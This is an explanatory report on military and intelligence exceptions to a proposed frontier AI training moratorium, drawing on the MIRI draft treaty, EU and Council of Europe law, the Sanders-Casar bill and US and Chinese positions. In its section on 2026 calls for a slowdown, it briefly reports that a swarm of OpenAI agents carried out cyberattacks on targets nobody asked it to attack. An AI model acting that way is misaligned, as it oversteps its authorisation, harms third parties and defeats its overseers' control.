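# Military and intelligence exceptions to a moratorium on frontier AI training

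## What a training moratorium forbids and where a military exception enters

A moratorium on frontier AI training is an international agreement that forbids training runs above a set size until stated conditions hold. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A training run is any computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. This includes the long first computation that produces a model and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Engineers measure a run's size by its number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). A military exception is a clause that lets a state train models for military or intelligence purposes when the moratorium would otherwise forbid it.

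No moratorium on frontier AI training is in force as of December 2026, so anyone negotiating or judging a military exception has to work from draft texts and the record of older treaties.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Public calls for a pause go back to at least 2023, but in 2026 companies that train frontier models began making them. On 4 June Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how far AI systems already speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic wrote that everyone would be better off if there were an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems. The headline of the Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) overstates this position. Anthropic wanted the option to exist, and it thought a real pause would require major companies in several countries,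 above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. It expected this to be harder than nuclear arms control, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. The chief executives followed in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said he was alarmed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked it to attack. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours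 on 12 September.

Slowing the pace of AI development is a much weaker measure than a moratorium. Amodei's essay specifies that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and two months later *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin attributes the preference for "pace" over "pause" to the industry's collective fatalism, a belief that if someone can invent the technology, someone eventually will. Martin also describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not exploit it.

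Washington did even less. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times noted in June that US officials had repeatedly argued that any slowdown risks handing China a decisive strategic edge. A government that signed a moratorium despite this worry would probably still feel it when the talks turned to its own armed forces and intelligence agencies.

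### What the MIRI draft forbids

The main example here is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist and that their numbers are best guesses. The draft is still useful because it is specific enough to test a military exception against it clause by clause.

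Its training rules depend on the size of the run:

| Size of the run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report beforehand, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring, approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP (the strict threshold) | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

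The strict threshold is low by industry standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore use training computation as a proxy, which inspectors can define and measure.

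A fixed limit on training computation restricts ability less as algorithms improve. The estimate used in the draft treaty is that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needs 9×10^24 FLOP at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, and sets the threshold low enough to leave some room for progress that happens anyway. The separate limit on further training covers models that already exist. Developers have openly released the parameters of many of them, and no treaty can recall those, but it can stop anyone from using large amounts of computation to improve them.

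Inspectors cannot see from the outside what a computer is calculating, so verification starts with the chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state must bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips) into a declared facility, where inspectors and instruments can check how the chips are being used. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would reach the limit. The limit also fits the training thresholds, because 16 such chips, running at a realistic but optimistic speed of about 1.6×10^16 operations a second, need roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Somebody with a small undeclared cluster could therefore stray into the monitored range, but would find it impractical to reach the forbidden one.

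The technical body, an international staff, receives the declarations, coordinates verification and keeps the list of approved techniques. Its director can change the thresholds immediately where delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council's initial members are the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the technical body. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites, also require consensus, so under the draft's wording the United States or China could block a visit to one of its own sites.

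A ministry of defence is under the same ban as everyone else. Article IV first binds the state itself ("Each Party agrees to not conduct training runs above these thresholds"), which includes its army and signals-intelligence agencies, and then requires it to stop companies and others in its jurisdiction. MIRI lists no military exception among the fifteen articles. The closest provision is for less intrusive verification at sensitive facilities, which changes how inspectors check the chips but does not change the ban.

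### State A's secret run

In a hypothetical case, two rivals, State A and State B, have both joined a moratorium with the thresholds above. State A's intelligence agency wants to train a cyber-defence model to find and repair weaknesses in the country's networks before an enemy uses them. The run would take 5×10^24 FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents. The agency wants to keep it secret because State B could learn from a description of the model which weaknesses State A is worried about.

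The run is five times the strict threshold, about as large as the training run for gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released openly in 2025. The cluster is 625 times the size that may stay undeclared. At 2025 prices, the chips alone would cost a little over $300 million, which a large state's intelligence service could easily afford, and they would finish the run within weeks. Hiding the building would be harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so State B may well know that the site exists without knowing what its chips are doing.

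The purpose is about as sympathetic as an intelligence agency's purposes get. State A may be entirely sincere about it.

### Four ways out of the ban

The most complete exemption is a scope exclusion, a clause that places military and intelligence activity outside the agreement. If State A had negotiated one, it would not need to seek permission for its run, justify it or notify anyone. State B would have no article to complain under, and the technical body would have no grounds to ask what the 10,000 chips were doing. The exclusion would depend on whether the facility was labelled as military or intelligence, and State A would choose that label itself.

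An exception that a state must invoke works differently, even if it permits exactly the same run. The ban applies to State A's agency, and State A must formally invoke a clause that lifts it for a particular run or facility. The invocation is a dated event that State B can respond to, and depending on the wording, State A may also have to inform somebody, give a reason or accept a limit. Much depends on who judges whether the clause's conditions are met. Under a self-judging clause, they are met whenever State A says so, while a reviewable clause allows someone else to examine the claim.

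The MIRI draft contains a case-by-case exception. Article IV lets the technical body authorise particular activities, including safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director deems safe. These authorisations can cover runs above the strict threshold, under the technical body's oversight. The wording does not limit them to civilian work, so State A could apply for one for its cyber-defence model. But it would have to describe the run to an international staff and train under their supervision, and State B could veto the authorisation if it held a seat on the Executive Council. This route is therefore nearly useless to an agency that wants to keep the run secret from State B.

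State A's remaining option is to withdraw, which under Article XV, as MIRI summarises it, requires twelve months' notice. During that year the technical body and the Council may take steps to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and that state must cooperate. State A would therefore reveal its intentions a year ahead and might lose the chips it meant to use. If it skipped the notice and started training, that would be a breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability before others can respond. Under the draft, unauthorised development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the state's real aim. The permitted responses range from sanctions to targeted cyber or military action, so State A could be attacked over a cyber-defence project.

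The draft as written therefore gives State A two ways out, but neither suits a secret training run. So a state in its position would press for a scope exclusion or an invocable exception while the text was still being negotiated.

The agency would also have to press for more than an exemption from the training limit. If the negotiators exempted military runs only from the threshold in Article IV, State A's chips would still have to sit in a declared facility under the cluster rule in Article V. Inspectors could still verify the chips' use under Article VII, and the research restrictions in Article VIII would still apply to any new training method the agency invented. State A could lawfully carry out the run but could not keep it secret. To allow secrecy, the exception would also have to cover the verification articles, which State B relies on to know that State A is complying with the rest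 of the agreement.

### Why critics call it a loophole

States would ban large training runs because they fear a model that escapes its developers' control or gives somebody the means to do enormous harm. That danger depends on the amount of computation, the data and the methods, but a military exception depends on who orders the run and why, so the word "loophole" fits. If a software company carried out State A's run instead of the intelligence agency, using the same code, data and chips, it would produce the same model with a different legal status. Scher and colleagues are chiefly worried about systems whose goals their makers failed to control, and that danger does not require a hostile owner.

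Secrecy, if anything, makes a military or intelligence exception harder to check. The first step in Amodei's September plan is to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can check how a company trains its models as well as what it releases. An intelligence agency could hardly offer that access for a secret training run.

Purposes can also change after training ends. Dawn Song, a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, reports from evaluation work that frontier AI agents can now discover and exploit real weaknesses in software. A model that can find these weaknesses for repair has most of what it needs to exploit them in an attack. Under the draft's thresholds, State A could retrain its finished model with up to 10^22 FLOP without reporting it to anyone. The agency's intentions would have been checked only once, when the exception was granted, and the model would still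 be usable after those intentions changed.

The purpose of a training run can matter when it narrows what the model can do. A system trained only to steer cars, or only to read scans, is plausibly less dangerous than a general-purpose model of the same size. The draft's carve-outs rest on that idea, and the technical body can check whether a model is in fact narrow. State A might argue that a model trained only on network traffic and malicious code is narrow in the same way. If it is right, it can make a credible application under the carve-out. A state needs a military exception mostly for runs that would fail such a check, or that it does not want anyone else to see.

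## How existing AI laws and draft bans treat military systems

A state that wants to exempt military and intelligence work from a moratorium can borrow wording from existing law. The European Union and the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation with 46 member states, both adopted binding rules on AI in 2024, and both largely exempted defence and national security. Most draft bans on advanced AI cover armies as well as companies, but no government has signed any of them.

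### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is mainly a product-safety law. It sets duties for companies that supply AI systems in the EU and for organisations that use them, with stricter duties for systems that could do more harm. Article 2(3) exempts systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also preserves member states' powers over national security.

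The exclusion depends on the system's purpose. It applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so a private contractor that builds a targeting system for an army is exempt from the Act, just as the army is. An intelligence agency's systems are not exempt simply because the agency owns them. If it lends one to the police for ordinary criminal cases, the Act applies to that use, and the police must make sure that the system complies.

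Many AI systems have both military and civilian uses. Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, whether the Act applies depends on the use. A supplier that offers a system for both uses must comply with the Act, but an army that uses the system for defence does not have to. The Act also does not cover military use of a system sold for civilian purposes, even if the army has not modified it. A military system comes under the Act once somebody uses it for another purpose, even temporarily.

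The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the Act counts models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models and report serious incidents. These duties apply to models on the EU market, so a company that sold such a model to both a defence ministry and the public would have to meet all of them. A ministry that trained a model for its own secret use would probably be exempt. The case of a contractor that trains a model solely for a ministry is less clear, because the exclusion in Article 2(3) refers to AI systems and the Act treats models separately, but the general reservation for national security would probably cover it.

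A purpose test is workable in the AI Act because the Act can still apply after a system's purpose changes. If State A's intelligence agency trains its cyber-defence model and later gives it to an electricity company, the company's use falls under the Act, and regulators can enforce the Act's requirements for such a system. A moratorium restricts training, which is over by the time the model changes hands, so a training ban with the EU wording could not take effect later in the same way.

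### The Council of Europe convention

According to Scholefield and colleagues, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United States and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. It requires governments to protect people's rights when public authorities use AI, and to address the risks from private use.

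Article 3 unconditionally excludes matters of national defence from the convention. A party also "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may choose to. This second exemption is given on the understanding that the activities will respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions.

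Both clauses apply based on the activity, regardless of who carries it out. They are also looser than the EU's exclusion, because an activity only has to be "related to" national security, whereas the AI Act requires an exclusively military or security purpose. The official explanatory report narrows this a little by keeping ordinary police work within the convention, along with dual-use systems insofar as their intended use is unrelated to national security. The convention can therefore cover a model for some uses but not others.

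Another paragraph of Article 3 matters more for a moratorium than either of these, because it excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights or democracy. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act similarly excludes work done before a system or model reaches the market, which is when most training happens.

### Draft treaties that cover armies

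The 2023 draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, has the plainest wording on armed forces. It requires each state to prohibit the "civilian or military development" of AI systems above a moratorium threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as in the MIRI draft. The ban also covers deployment, transfer, possession and use. Read literally, it would require an army to give up any model it already had above the threshold, which goes further than the MIRI draft. A parallel clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence for civilian or military purposes, however little computation they take.

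The draft also requires states to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips, with no exception for military sites. Only one duty differs between civilian and military projects. Civilian developers must share evidence of dangerous AI development through a special channel, while for military projects the draft relies on the state's own duty to report. A government that could not accept these terms would have to withdraw, which it could do on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

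Some plans forbid national projects of every kind and exempt a single international one. Under the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, member states would impose a moratorium on all advanced AI development outside one jointly supported institution. In the version that Scholefield and colleagues summarise, the consortium would develop the models above 10^24 FLOP. The exemption depends on who trains the model rather than why, so neither an army nor a hospital could qualify by citing its purpose. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty has a similar joint laboratory for models above 10^23 FLOP, but bans even that laboratory from exceeding 2.5×10^25 FLOP. An intelligence agency would struggle to keep a training run secret from a rival that helped to manage the laboratory.

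In their own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption for an international institute. The treaty would require developers above a computation threshold to pass audits, instead of imposing a moratorium. National AI safety institutes could have development paused if they judged the risk unacceptable. The treaty would "ideally" apply to both civilian and military models. That qualifier weakens the commitment considerably, since the other provisions on coverage have none. The United States and China, for instance, "would need to" be parties.

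Even with full military coverage, the Conditional Treaty might do little to reassure a rival. Only an institute in the developer's country may be able to run evaluations that need security clearance, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. For example, State A's own institute would evaluate State A's cyber-defence model, and State B would receive the finding from a branch of a government it distrusts.

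Not every proposal by researchers covers armies. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues leave out military AI, as the European texts do. They propose that states license large training runs and restrict trade in AI products with countries that an international organisation has not certified. Among these proposals, theirs most resembles existing trade and product regulation.

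### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill would bind only the United States. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

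It is unclear whether *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would bind the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Sanders and Casar write in their official summary that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, but they neither name nor exempt the military or the intelligence agencies. Whether the ban covers them therefore depends on how the bill defines "person" and "entity". "Person" alone would probably not cover them, because the US Supreme Court applied a long-standing presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019) that the word does not include the federal government. "Entity" is broader and could include a government department, but a court might hesitate to read so general a word as limiting the armed forces.

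The penalties suit companies better than government departments. Entities that break the ban face the "corporate death penalty", or dissolution, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison. Nobody can dissolve the Department of Defense this way, though a prosecutor could in principle charge an official. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is awkward if they mean the ban to bind the state, because the US Atomic Energy Act forbids any person to develop an atomic weapon but expressly exempts the government's own weapons programme.

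Other descriptions of the bill also suggest that it is aimed at companies. The 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents it as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". Stan reports that after the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says firms would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, a step that a classified model would never reach.

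Yet armed forces might want some of the abilities that the bill targets. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to deceive people. According to the official summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". That wording leaves room for authorised cyberattacks, and an intelligence agency would say that its own are authorised.

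In March, Sanders had used different wording in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). That bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, whoever owns them, until Congress passes safety and labour laws. It contains no military exemption. It would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on the energy use and financing of each AI data centre. Read literally, this would include secret ones. The drafters more likely had only companies in mind, since the bill's findings consist almost entirely of remarks by technology executives and researchers. Without an explicit clause, a court or a later administration would have to decide what Congress meant.

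### How far the precedents reach

State A's run, at 5×10^24 FLOP, is a useful test of these texts. The table compares how they would treat it with how they would treat the same run by a software company:

| Text | Run by State A's intelligence agency | Same run by a software company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Allowed | Allowed, with duties once the model is on the market |
| Council of Europe convention | Allowed | Allowed, with protection of rights once the model is in use |
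| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Forbidden outside the consortium | Forbidden outside the consortium |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audit and possible pause, if the threshold is low enough | The same |
| Trager and colleagues' plan | Not covered | Licence required |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Too small for the pause; the ban on superintelligence may not bind the agency | Too small for the pause; the ban on superintelligence applies |

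The two adopted texts would allow both training runs. Their negotiators decided that rules on products and rights should not apply to the armed forces. Neither text bans training, so the negotiators never had to decide whether such a ban should exempt the armed forces.

The legislative history of the EU AI Act is good evidence of what governments ask for. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. In December 2022 the member states, through the Council of the EU, agreed a position that also excluded systems for defence and national security, and the final Act kept this wider exclusion. Governments that bargained for it in a product-safety law will probably ask for at least as much in a moratorium on training frontier models.

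But the two exclusions partly reflect the limits on each organisation's powers. The Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the Council of Europe's statute puts national defence outside its remit, so negotiators could not easily have included defence. The convention's clause on national security is better evidence of what negotiators wanted, since the statute did not require it.

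The texts are also not independent of each other. All 27 EU members belong to the Council of Europe, and the Commission negotiated the convention on the EU's behalf while the AI Act was still before EU legislators. China took no part in either negotiation, so the texts offer little basis for predicting what it would demand. The American signature on the convention is only slightly better evidence of what the United States would demand.

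Miotti, Wasil and the others could include armies in their draft bans because they didn't need any defence ministry's consent. The drafts therefore show what they think a ban requires, but give little evidence of what a government would accept.

The larger difficulty with using the AI Act as a precedent is that a moratorium depends on reciprocity. If France uses a military system that never went through the Act's checks, a German hospital buying diagnostic software loses nothing, and Germany has little reason to object. Under a moratorium, each state gives up dangerous training in return for the others doing the same, so an exclusion for State A's agencies takes away part of what State B was promised. States have accepted limits on their armed forces in reciprocal agreements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which forbids armies to have chemical weapons. A negotiator should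 therefore expect a request for EU-style wording, but need not accept the AI Act as a precedent for granting it.

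## What the United States and China say about limits on military AI

A moratorium would need the consent of at least the United States and China to work. As of early December 2026, neither government had publicly accepted an international limit on AI training, military or civilian, or any outside verification of its AI programmes. Both have said they accept some limits on how their armed forces use AI.

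A limit on use applies when someone uses a finished model, for example by requiring an officer to approve each strike. A limit on training applies earlier and prevents the model from existing. State A's intelligence agency could promise that its cyber-defence model will never act without a human's approval, train it as planned, and keep the promise. State B would still face a rival with a model well above the strict threshold, and State A could abandon the promise at any time without training a new model.

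### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its policy in a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He starts seven projects. One develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another is meant to turn intelligence into new weapons in hours rather than years. A third gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models at all classification levels.

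The memorandum contains no limit on training. Supporters of a moratorium worry most about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Hegseth mentions this danger only once, when he tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He is writing about how quickly to deploy models, and the department might rank the two risks differently for a much more capable system. Still, a moratorium would require the department to reverse the ranking it has stated.

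Hegseth wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He doesn't order the department to train its own frontier model. He also promises substantial spending on computing capacity and a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Some of the strategy is secret. Hegseth orders faster work on "special initiatives" in several classified annexes, including one sent separately with the memorandum. The initiatives could include large training runs or have nothing to do with training, and a foreign government cannot tell which from the public text. China would have to assume that an American military exception might cover whatever is in the annexes.

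A presidential memorandum of June 2026 extended the policy to other agencies. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memorandum directs the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. The intelligence agencies are therefore meant to rely on the same companies as the armed forces.

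### Commercial laboratories and classified work

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, Annett and Giordano describe plans to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. Anthropic had already built Claude Gov, versions of Claude for national security customers that handle classified material more readily than the public models. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data.

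In each case, a company carries out the large, expensive training run for the general market, and a smaller amount of further training produces the military version. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word). Further training of a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of intelligence reports would therefore take about 6×10^21 FLOP, which the MIRI draft would allow without a report. A hundred times as much text would take about 6×10^23 FLOP, which is over the draft's limit of 10^23 for further training of an existing model.

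An army could therefore adapt its existing models, within limits, without a military exception, but it would need one to get better models. If a moratorium stopped the companies' large training runs, Hegseth's 30-day rule would soon have no new releases to apply to.

This reliance on companies makes it hard to write a narrow exception for the United States. An exception for only the government's own training runs would be little use to a department that buys its models. An exception that also covered contractors could apply to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which train most of the American models that a moratorium would be meant to stop. They could continue that training under defence contracts, with the same engineers and chips.

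Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was about limits on the use of Claude. The company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In his January memorandum, Hegseth had ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts within 180 days, and he demanded that Anthropic accept it. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work the same day. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

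Neither side in that dispute proposed a limit on how large a model anyone could train, but the dispute gives some indication of how the department would react to one. The department would not let a supplier rule out two uses, so it is unlikely to welcome a treaty that rules out the next model altogether. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic offered nothing in return for its restrictions, whereas under a moratorium China would give up the same training. The threat to use the Defense Production Act matters more for verification, because if the government can compel a company to do military work, inspectors cannot assume that a civilian laboratory's training runs are civilian.

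### Trump on guardrails and regulation

President Trump's position has shifted since September, but not towards limits on training. He first dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China win the race, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). At the White House summit with Xi Jinping later that month, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

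In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November, the day he met Xi again in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Trump's condition about China is the most useful part of these remarks for a negotiator. A moratorium that bound both countries equally would in principle satisfy it, provided Washington could verify compliance and American officials did not think China was abusing a military exception. Trump has not publicly applied the condition to military training, and his opposition to "robust regulation" seems to rule out a ban on large training runs, whoever carries them out.

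### China's stated position

China has called for restraint in military AI for longer than the Trump administration has, but it has carefully limited what that restraint would cover. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, then clarified that the ban should not cover developing them. It also defined such weapons narrowly, as systems that nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China very little.

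In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to the same UN forum, arguing that weapon systems should stay under human control and that states, especially the major powers, should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes China's warning that military AI could lead to "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and damage the global strategic balance. China also urged states to exercise self-restraint in research and development. This is the closest the position paper comes to a limit on training, but each state would decide for itself what restraint required. China proposed no threshold or inspections, and it accepted that states may develop AI for legitimate national defence.

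China's industrial policy is about as competitive as Hegseth's memorandum. AI is central to the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which, as Lonergan notes, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". In its guidance for the plan, the Communist Party also tells the armed forces to speed up "intelligentisation", the Chinese military's term for building AI into weapons, command and planning. The plan states ambitions rather than a negotiating position, but Chinese officials would still have to explain to their own armed forces why a moratorium should interrupt it.

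China's record on international texts is mixed:

| Text | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call to action on military AI, REAIM summit in The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US-led political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Did not join | Launched it |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | Abstained | Voted for |
| "Blueprint for action", REAIM summit in Seoul, 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
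| UN resolution on AI in the military domain, 2024 | Voted for | Voted for |
| Declaration of the REAIM summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. None of the texts in the table is binding or limits the size of a training run. Even so, only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit in A Coruña signed its declaration. The United States had endorsed the two earlier summit texts under President Biden, so its refusal to sign in 2026 probably reflects the change of administration.

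Two other UN resolutions are closer precedents for a military exception. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese draft on helping poorer countries to develop AI. Each government supported the other's text, and both texts apply only to AI outside the military domain. The two governments agreed to exclude military AI at a time when they agreed on little else. This was easy because neither resolution imposed duties, but drafters from both foreign ministries would probably start with the same exclusion in a moratorium.

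### Chinese military use of civilian AI

There is much less public evidence about China's classified AI work than about that of the United States. China has a long-standing policy of "military-civil fusion", under which companies and universities are supposed to share technology with the armed forces. In 2024 researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army published a paper on ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built from a model openly released by the American company Meta. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company could not enforce them in China.

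Procurement records are better evidence that the practice is widespread. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups were still the largest suppliers, but most of the organisations that won several contracts were civilian companies and universities without a long history of defence work. Procurement notices have also mentioned models from DeepSeek, a private company.

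This evidence suggests that China too would want an exception broad enough to cover companies. It does not show that the Chinese military has trained a frontier model itself, and ChatBIT was tiny compared with the models a moratorium would cover. China may also feel less need to ask for an exception openly, because its armed forces could later use a model that a Chinese company had trained under a civilian authorisation, and foreign inspectors might not find out.

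### Human control and the incident channel

In their countries' first joint limit on military AI, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed on 16 November 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement limits the use of AI in that one decision and has no verification attached. It required little of either side, since neither had said it wanted to let a machine make the decision. A government could honour it while training models of any size, including models that advise the person who decides.

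The two governments took up AI again in 2026. After Trump's visit to China in May, a foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the proposal left out export controls on chips. These controls are Washington's main tool for limiting Chinese training.

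Xi's state visit to Washington produced an agreement a few days later. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments then published similar texts, which ChinaTechNews.com Staff quote side by side. Both announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House text uses the terms "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the text from China's State Council, its cabinet, uses "AI" in both places. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short official announcement, also uses "AI".

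*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", but that the Chinese texts do not do so. Trump uses the term for AI in general, while Scher and colleagues use it for systems far more capable than people. If negotiators banned "superintelligence" without defining it, Washington and Beijing could have different ideas of what they had banned, a problem that a threshold in FLOP would avoid.

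The Chinese readout of the summit, as quoted by Lonergan, also affirms that "AI must be kept under human control", a principle that the White House text on the dialogue lacks. This principle is broader than the nuclear statement because it covers more than one kind of decision. It is also vaguer, because an official could read it as a reason to stop training models that nobody can control, or merely as a reason to keep a person involved in decisions.

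Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. China's foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News that found no major breakthroughs. As described in September, the incident channel is for reporting that something has gone wrong, and each government decides what to report. Such a channel could one day also carry questions about a suspicious training run.

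Lonergan calls these steps confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. She writes that they are not arms control because they come without enforcement or verification and would not restrain innovation in either country. That seems right for everything the two governments announced in September.

### The Shenzhen understanding

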